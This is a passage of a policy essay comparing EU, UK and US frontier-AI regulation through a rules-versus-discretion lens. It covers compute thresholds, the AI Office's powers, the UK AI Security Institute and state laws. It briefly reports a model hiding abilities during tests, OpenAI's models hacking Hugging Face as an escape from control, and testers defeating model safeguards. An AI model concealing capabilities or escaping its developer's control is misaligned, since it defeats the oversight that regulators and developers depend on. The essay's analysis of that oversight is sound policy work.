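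Tests also lose value once companies have a reason to do well on them. Gasser et al. (2026) observe in *AI's Measurement Trap* that developers already organise their work around public benchmarks and safety audits. Replacing each spoiled test with a new one leaves regulators permanently behind. Stelling and colleagues mention that a model might also hide its abilities during a test. An agency might therefore have to keep some tests secret, which would make its decisions harder to predict and challenge.

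Giving an agency power to update a compute threshold is a compromise. US export controls on AI chips show how quickly an agency can update a limit. After the Commerce Department restricted certain chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified versions in China that stayed within the limits. The department changed the rule a year later and waived the usual 30-day wait. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The rule stayed general in form, but redrawing a limit in response to one company's latest product is close to giving that company an order.

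SB 53 is more cautious, because the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. All three criteria favour thresholds based on compute over those based on capability. They make the law predictable, but they also make it harder to adopt a measure that tracks danger more closely.

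Making a threshold more accurate therefore requires more judgement. A fixed compute threshold requires almost none, an updated one requires some every year, and a capability test requires a good deal for every model. The EU combines a fixed threshold with a power to designate individual models below it, so the final step there is openly case by case. A general capability test comes close to a case-by-case decision when it covers only a few developers.

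How accurate a threshold should be depends on what happens to a model that crosses it. If the developer only has to publish a plan and report incidents, including a harmless model by mistake does little damage, so a crude compute threshold set fairly low is good enough. If crossing the threshold can stop a release, wrongly including or excluding a model could do serious damage, and the extra judgement needed for a more accurate test is easier to justify. A statute could use compute to determine which developers must test their models and report the results, then use the results to determine which models face stricter limits. Officials would still have to judge the most capable models one at a time, but they could publish the pass mark and the permitted inference compute before the developer began training.

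## Where does the EU's policy fall?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets general rules for frontier models and gives officials wide powers to enforce them on individual models. The rules cover classes of models and apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to use its AI Office to demand access to a particular model, require changes to it or take it off the market.

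### Which models pose a "systemic risk"

The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that the lower tier covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can produce language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

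The upper tier covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, the law presumes a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, is above that threshold, so a model can now be in the upper tier and still far behind the frontier.

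The threshold is a general rule that a developer can check before it pays for a training run. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. But officials have discretion over models both above and below the threshold. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception, and the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts.

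An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model, including the model's size, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The annex does not assign weights to these factors, so two officials could disagree about the same model. A wrong decision would do modest damage, because designation adds duties but does not stop a release.

The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This lets the EU keep its threshold current more easily than California can, but developers have to trust the Commission not to change it with one company's model in mind. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026.

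### Broad duties and a voluntary code

Developers in the upper tier must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission and protect their models against theft and misuse. *AI Models With Systemic Risks Given Pointers on Complying With EU Rules* (Chee, 2025) summarises these duties. The duties apply to every developer in the tier, but they are broad principles. The Act does not specify which tests developers must run or how much risk is acceptable.

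A Code of Practice supplies much of the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including companies and researchers, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release. It usually must bring in outside evaluators too. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

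Each company therefore sets its own limits on risk, much as it does under California's SB 53. The main difference is that officials in Brussels see the company's full reasoning and can challenge it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most developers of the most advanced models have now signed.

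Meta did not break the law by refusing, because a developer can show in other ways that it meets its duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments usually called the AI Omnibus, clarified the Code's status. It removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, and its preamble confirms that following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

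This lets a developer look for a better method than the Code's, which fits Hayek's view that nobody knows the best method in advance. But signatories cannot be sure they have done enough, and a company that refuses to sign has to satisfy the same office that organised the drafting. The Code is therefore less voluntary than it looks, because so much depends on that office's opinion.

### What the Commission can do to a single model

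The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them. Its powers vary in how much they leave to officials:

| Power | When the Commission may use it | Rule or discretion? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | When it needs them to assess compliance | Mostly rule |
| Evaluate a model | When documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | Mixed |
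| Require a developer to meet its basic duties | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Mixed |
| Require a developer to reduce a risk | When an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" | Mixed |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Mostly discretion |
| Keep a model off the market temporarily | When there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | Mostly discretion |
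| Fine a developer | After an intentional or negligent breach | Rule for the maximum, discretion for the amount |

Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 91*, an information request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A developer can be fined solely for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

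The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so it has stopping power, a public authority's legal power to delay, restrict or withdraw a particular model. SB 53 gives no official a similar power. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 93*, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to make a developer reduce a risk, but not to have a model withdrawn. Read literally, this wording would require stronger evidence to make a developer add a safeguard than to remove its model from the market.

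A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires officials to choose the least burdensome measure that works. Even so, a developer learns little more from "necessary and appropriate" than from the "safe and secure" licence, and cannot work out before training which test result would lead to a withdrawal.

In July 2026, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which adds procedural detail on evaluations and fines. It lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access that employees have. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare a model for the test but also to dispute the result.

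The same regulation gives developers some protection. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can see most of the evidence, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Because these rules limit the Commission, its power to fine resembles ordinary law enforcement more than a minister's order.

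The power to block a model temporarily has weaker limits. The paragraph that creates it mentions neither a hearing nor an end date. The Commission also based the regulation on two articles of the Act that concern arrangements for evaluations and fines, so a developer might argue in court that a power to block a release goes beyond those articles. Emergencies may justify a power of this kind, but legislators could have written it into the Act with a time limit, as the early ordoliberals expected of exceptional measures.

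The Commission prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. If, during a dialogue under Article 93, the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is quick and flexible, but it is a form of outcome-steering because the result is negotiated. Other developers can learn from it only if the Commission publishes what it accepted and why.

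### The first requests and a test of incident reporting

The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose law firm represents developers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported them two days later in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission announced them on 1 September.

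A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office avoided singling out one company by writing to the whole industry at once, and the requests were fairly close to a general disclosure duty. But the Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders could not check whether it had left anyone out.

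The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people, about one for each company that received a request. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, counted over 40 safety staff among the office's more than 140. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

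A small staff gives officials more discretion in practice, because they have to choose which companies to investigate. They also have to rely more on what developers tell them.

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the Commission could enforce the reporting duty. It is unclear whether OpenAI told the AI Office before disclosing the hack publicly. When reporters asked about this and similar incidents at Anthropic, the Commission's spokesman said officials were in close contact with the companies but gave no details, The Star reported.

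It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the hack under the Act. The Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A hack that did no lasting damage might not meet any of these conditions. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches fits the case better. OpenAI had signed the Code, but a developer that had not signed could argue that it didn't have to report. California's law has a similar gap. Legislators in both places could close it with a general rule requiring developers to report any escape from their control, even if it causes no harm.

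Even under a perfect reporting duty, the public would not have known whether OpenAI complied, because these reports go to the AI Office in confidence. The Commission could publish the date it received a report without revealing technical details, so that outsiders could see whether developers were meeting their deadlines.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems were due to start. High-risk systems are those that companies and governments use for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or policing, or build into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus postponed the rules for sensitive uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

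It also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on companies offering AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported before the ban began. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if they foreseeably produce such material and their developers have not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. Hayek would have objected to the word "reasonable", but the ban is a general rule.

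The third change centralised supervision. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from another company in the same group. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas that already have specialist regulators.

A developer with a popular chatbot therefore no longer risks 27 national interpretations of the same rule. But the Commission, which now writes guidance, investigates, negotiates and imposes fines, also has an interest in the result because it wants European AI companies to catch up with American and Chinese ones. In 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres. An independent agency would come closer to the Freiburg writers' neutral referee than the Commission, which promotes some of the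 companies it oversees, though Landis's experience with the airlines shows that independence does not prevent capture.

#### Did the delay breach Eucken's demand for constancy?

The delay violated Eucken's standard. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, so for eight months companies did not know whether to prepare for August 2026. Those that prepared on time spent money that slower competitors could keep. Kydland and Prescott's argument also suggests that companies that expect another delay will prepare late and then lobby for one.

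The EU had a fairly good excuse for the delay. The technical standards that were supposed to explain what the duties require were not ready, and some governments had not set up the authorities that would enforce them. If the EU had kept to its timetable, the deadline would not have moved, but companies would have had little idea what to do by then. The final Omnibus is also more predictable than the Commission's proposal. Lawfare reports that the proposal linked the start date to the readiness of the standards, whereas the final version fixed the dates.

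The breach was therefore limited, and it hardly affected frontier developers' duties for their models. A second postponement would be much harder to excuse, because the EU has now had time to learn how long standards take to develop.

### Wörsdörfer's objections, three years later

Wörsdörfer (2023), in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, assessed the draft law by the standards of his "ordoliberalism 2.0" and raised seven objections. The final Act, as amended by the Omnibus, answers some of them:

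| Objection to the draft | What the law does now |
|---|---|
| Companies assess most of their own high-risk systems | Little change, but the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself |
| Private bodies write technical standards with little public control | Little change |
| People harmed by AI have no right to complain | They can complain to a national authority and ask for an explanation of some decisions |
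| Workers have too little protection | Employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions, with few exceptions, and from December 2027 must tell workers about high-risk systems |
| Seven kinds of oversight body have unclear roles | The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but many bodies share the rest |
| Enforcement lacks money and staff | The AI Office has grown but is still small |
| The law neglects environmental damage | Developers must document the energy use of general-purpose models, but most other measures are voluntary |

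His main concern was that companies would judge their own compliance. Under the draft, the maker of a high-risk system would usually decide whether the system met the law. Where the draft required an outside assessor, the company would pay the fee, which gave the assessor a reason to be lenient. The final Act did not adopt the independent audits he wanted, and self-assessment is still the normal procedure for most sensitive uses.

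He also criticised the EU for leaving standards to private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC, where industry has much more influence than consumer groups. Some of their decisions are political, such as how much bias in a hiring system is acceptable. The standards were late, which the EU gave as a reason for postponing the rules. Relying on these organisations has therefore made the law less predictable as well as less democratic.

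The new right to complain answers only part of his third objection. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), members of the public can report AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its developer. But a developer can go to court if the Commission restricts its model, while people at risk from the model would find it much harder to challenge a decision to leave it on the market. Lenel made the same criticism of German merger law in the 1970s.

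Most of Wörsdörfer's remedies would give public authorities more to do. He worries that companies would have too much discretion and says much less about officials having too much. But in a footnote he restates the ordoliberal case against process policy, adding that many such decisions are made out of public view. That criticism applies more strongly to the final Act than to the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models and so no power to withdraw such a model.

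The Commission could address much of this criticism without new legislation. It could publish guidelines on when it would consider a withdrawal "necessary and appropriate", including the kinds of test result that would count and the safeguards a developer could add instead. It could also publish a short account of each binding commitment it accepts, with trade secrets removed, and apply the same terms to the next developer with a similar model.

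## Where does the UK's policy fall?

The United Kingdom has no general AI law and no law specific to frontier models. Existing regulators apply their own laws to AI, a government institute tests frontier models with the developers' consent, and the state supports British AI companies with public money. This is closer to steering than the EU's policy, although British officials can rarely compel a frontier developer to do anything.

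### The bill that never arrived

Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That July's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, mentioned such legislation, but ministers never introduced a bill. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals.

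Andy Burnham, who has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, wants to put AI "centre stage" when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to develop a global code. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less keen on new law at home. He told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

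Narayan argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control. He said the country lacks the power supply and data centres to build one, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, called this an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the copyright owner, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime, and it can also train abroad. Getty Images dropped part of its case against the developer Stability AI because Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

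Even a strict copyright law would be a poor substitute for a safety law, because a developer that paid for every text it used could still build a dangerous model. The government is also subsidising the data centres that Narayan said the country lacked.

Within days he sounded more willing to legislate. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him as promising on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government proposed new AI powers, but put them in a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament.

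### Five principles and many regulators

The current approach dates from a white paper that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published in March 2023. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress.

For example, the financial regulator would apply the principles to banks, and the medicines regulator would apply them to AI in medical devices. Ministers gave the principles no legal force, but the white paper expected Parliament to later give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to them. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee still thought the sector-by-sector approach was right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

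The principles hardly amount to a framework on their own. They are general, but a company can predict very little from them, and nobody can take a regulator to court merely for ignoring them. If a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, the regulators for finance, data protection and equality could each interpret "fairness" differently.

The system is more predictable than this suggests, because the bank must also obey laws on discrimination, personal data and lending, whether or not it uses AI. Regulators therefore decide most cases under rules Parliament has made, and the principles mainly influence how they use the discretion those rules leave them.

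Regulating AI by sector works much better for the uses of AI than for frontier models. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is neither a medical device nor a financial product, so it may not fall within any regulator's field. If it doesn't, the UK has no rule for the developer to follow and no official with the authority to decide the case.

The government's Regulating for Growth Bill would give regulators a stronger legal duty to promote economic growth, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Regulators would then be legally required to consider growth, while the AI principles would remain advisory. Each regulator would still have the protective duties in its own statute.

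According to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), the same bill would create "sandboxes", in which businesses can test new products, including AI, in real-world settings under controlled conditions. As with grants, a sandbox would be close to a general rule only if it were open to any company that met published conditions.

### How the AI Security Institute works

The UK's main source of knowledge about frontier models is its AI Security Institute. Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it in February 2025. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it has more than 100 technical specialists.

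Developers let the institute test their models, often before release, under voluntary agreements, since no statute gives it a right of access. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* (2024) that the institute had early on been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at a summit in November 2023. MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused.

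The institute's staff test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, or act without human control. They also try to get around its safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that this was becoming harder. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one model, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later.

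In April 2026 the institute published the results of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

When the institute finds a problem, it tells the developer. In 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI said some of them led to fixes. If a developer disagrees with the findings, the institute can warn ministers or publish its results, but it cannot delay the release or require a fix. A developer that disliked the publicity could refuse the institute access to its next model.

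### Steering by persuasion

Voluntary testing is a mild form of outcome-steering, because officials examine one model at a time and try to influence what its developer does with it. They have no legal pass mark, deadline for their decision or appeals procedure. On 12 October, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". That gives a developer no more guidance than the "safe and secure" licence, and the developer is free to ignore it.

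Persuasion has some advantages. Testers can change their methods for each new model without waiting for legislation, a flexibility Landis would have valued. Developers may also be more open with scientists who cannot fine them.

But the government has to bargain for access, and it is not in a strong position. Narayan told Parliament that officials had worked with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks took place at a royal gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. The institute was then able to test the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A legal right of access would not depend on such talks, but a foreign developer might respond to it by keeping a model out of the UK.

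The government also needs the models for its own work. In two pilot programmes, officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan has announced an urgent extension. In 2025, ministers signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services. A government that wants to buy a company's products and attract its investment may hesitate to criticise the company's latest model, and outsiders have little way of telling whether it has held back.

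### New powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates security rules for essential services, such as energy, health and drinking water. The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow.

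Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. By her account, it would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models or make them run tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith also objected that the government had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it.

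Her complaint about procedure is strong on ordoliberal grounds. Ministers would fill in the important details later through regulations, which Parliament can normally only accept or reject as a whole. The powers would come closer to a framework if the regulations specified which models they cover, what officials may demand and when a developer can appeal.

The clause also covers less than a frontier AI law would, because it applies only where there is a connection to essential services. A model that is dangerous in other ways could fall outside it. Narayan has said the government is considering how companies might report near misses. A duty to report them could cover escapes like the one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which California's definition missed. But the duty would have to apply to developers, not just to hospitals and power companies.

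Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted the bill to go further. His amendment proposed regulations that would let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". This blunt power to stop AI might contain an agent running on British computers, but it would do little about a model that British customers use through a data centre in Virginia.

### Competition rules written for one company

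The UK has much stronger powers over large technology companies under competition law. Since January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, and a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA can then write conduct requirements for that company alone and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

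The CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025. The designation included the AI summaries that appear above search results but left out the Gemini assistant for now. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their articles out of those summaries without disappearing from ordinary search results.

The EU's Digital Markets Act gives every gatekeeper the same list of duties, whereas a company in the UK learns its duties only after the CMA designates it. The British approach is therefore closer to outcome-steering. It can also deal with products that legislators did not foresee, as the proposal on AI summaries shows. The CMA has to consult before it imposes a requirement, and a specialist tribunal can review its decisions, so its discretion has limits that the AI Security Institute's informal influence lacks.

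The CMA still negotiates some of its decisions. In February 2026 it proposed to accept commitments from Apple and Google on how they run their app stores, instead of imposing formal requirements. Ministers have also influenced the authority. In January 2025, when they wanted regulators to do more for growth, they replaced its chairman with a former head of Amazon's UK business. A year earlier, the House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) had called for nearly the opposite emphasis, urging the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to guard against regulatory capture.

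The government plans a Competition Reform Bill to make the CMA's investigations faster and more predictable, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Predictability would help the companies under investigation, but publishing clearer criteria would make investigations more predictable than speeding them up would.

### Public money for British AI

State support is the part of British policy where officials most openly choose results. The main measures differ in how much they leave to others:

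| Measure | Public support | Who chooses? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Officials pick British AI companies to invest in or supply with computing time |
| National supercomputer in Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | Ministers chose the site; researchers apply to use it |
| AI growth zones | Faster planning and grid connections, and cheaper electricity in some areas | Ministers pick the zones; companies decide whether to build there |
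| Advance purchase of AI chips | Up to £100 million | The government promises to buy British chips that meet a performance standard |

The chip scheme is closest to a general rule because any British company that meets the standard could in principle qualify. The scheme resembles the prizes that Acemoglu and colleagues suggest. The Sovereign AI Unit is the clearest case of steering. Its backing may also help the companies it chooses attract private money.

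The sums are too small to create a British rival to the leading developers. The unit's whole budget would cover about a week of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026. The money could matter more in specialised fields, such as drug discovery or chip design, where a company can do well with far less computing power.

### Flexibility or a statute?

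Narayan's (2026) best argument for the present approach is that laws achieve little without people who can enforce them. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he recalled that early laws to protect children in factories failed until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833. He is right about the need for expertise, but those inspectors also had a statute to enforce and a legal right to enter the mills, while the AI Security Institute's expert staff have neither.

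Ministers also want to keep the scope of regulation narrow. "We regulate only where we must", the government told the Lords in a July 2026 debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (transcript in Westminster Brief). Smith's commercial argument for restraint is that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and would suffer if developers held them back. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

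Those figures are weaker evidence than she suggests. The UK had no AI statute, so the delays there must have had other causes, such as data protection law or the developers' own commercial plans. Even if the EU's AI rules explained the whole difference between the two figures, they would have affected only about one release in 25. That could still be a serious loss if the missing models were the ones that find security flaws first.

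Two parliamentary committees have argued for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a new AI bill and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The committee made 20 recommendations in September, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions and a due diligence duty on both developers and the businesses that use their models. Ministers had two months to reply, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

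The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, deals more directly with frontier models. It lists ten gaps in British policy, including no legal access to models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to halt deployment. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that voluntary cooperation does not settle what happens when the institute and a developer disagree about a model's safety. It wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

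Parliament could close the first of these gaps without giving anyone power over releases. A short statute could require every developer that offers a frontier model in the UK to give the institute access a fixed number of days before release, and to respond to its findings in writing. The institute could still choose and change the tests. Developers would know about the duty before training, and none could gain an advantage over competitors by refusing.

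A power to halt deployment is harder to design, partly because it would come too late for some models. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A British order cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Only a check before release would help with those models, and the UK would need the cooperation of the country where the developer is based to carry it out.

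## Where do US laws and federal policy fall?

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. A few states have passed general disclosure laws, while the federal government relies on executive orders, export licences and deals with particular companies. State policy is therefore much closer to setting general rules than federal policy is, although some members of Congress want a general federal law.

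### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires only large developers to have a safety framework, but every frontier developer must post a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must give the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. The firm notes that these reports are public, whereas developers in the EU send similar information to regulators.

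The $500 million revenue threshold may cover more companies than it appears to, because affiliates' revenue counts towards it and those affiliates could include major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A start-up that a large technology company controls might therefore need a safety framework before it sells anything.

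Legislators softened SB 53 considerably before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The second change helps explain why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack. Senator Wiener called this gap in the reporting rules a mistake, but it came at least partly from a deliberate amendment.

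New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had complained that the first version imposed duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. That version also forbade developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a phrase about as vague as "safe and secure". The amended law drops the ban and follows California closely:

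| Feature | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents | Largely the same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
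| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office |

New York's penalties were originally to be ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The RAISE Act does nearly as well as SB 53 on the four-part test. It is slightly less predictable because the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules as well as enforce them. The office could require developers to report near misses on its own authority, whereas California would have to wait for its legislature to act. But developers will not know their full duties until the office has written its rules.

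The office may also accept federal rules in place of the state's incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If Congress created a similar reporting duty, a developer might need to file only one report.

CSIS finds that states have mostly passed modest bills that match existing industry practice, while stricter ones have failed. The RAISE Act's history fits that pattern, but California has since gone further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws in the autumn of 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). These assessments could make up for SB 53's lack of outside checks. They will also involve more judgement about individual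 models, so it will matter a great deal whether the assessors work to published criteria.

### The executive order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. He wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later.

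An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The order instead created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states, required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.

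There is a good case for one national standard. A developer normally releases the same model in every state, so California's legislators can in effect set a rule for people in Texas who never voted for them. Fifty sets of reporting deadlines would also waste money without making anyone safer. California applied the same reasoning to its own cities and counties when SB 53 barred them from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks.

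But the burden of conflicting frontier laws is still small, since a developer that complies with SB 53 has already done most of what New York will require. State laws also let legislators learn from one another's mistakes, which a follower of Hayek would value. For example, if New York's office receives useful reports within 72 hours, California will have evidence that its 15-day deadline is too long.

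The order's main weakness was that it challenged state rules before Congress had written any to replace them. If a court had struck down SB 53, large developers would have been freed from a general duty with nothing to replace it. The word "onerous" also let officials choose which laws to challenge, and the threat to withhold money let them bargain with each state separately. In that respect the administration was steering state legislatures, even though it wanted a uniform rule for companies.

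### What the order of 2 June 2026 does

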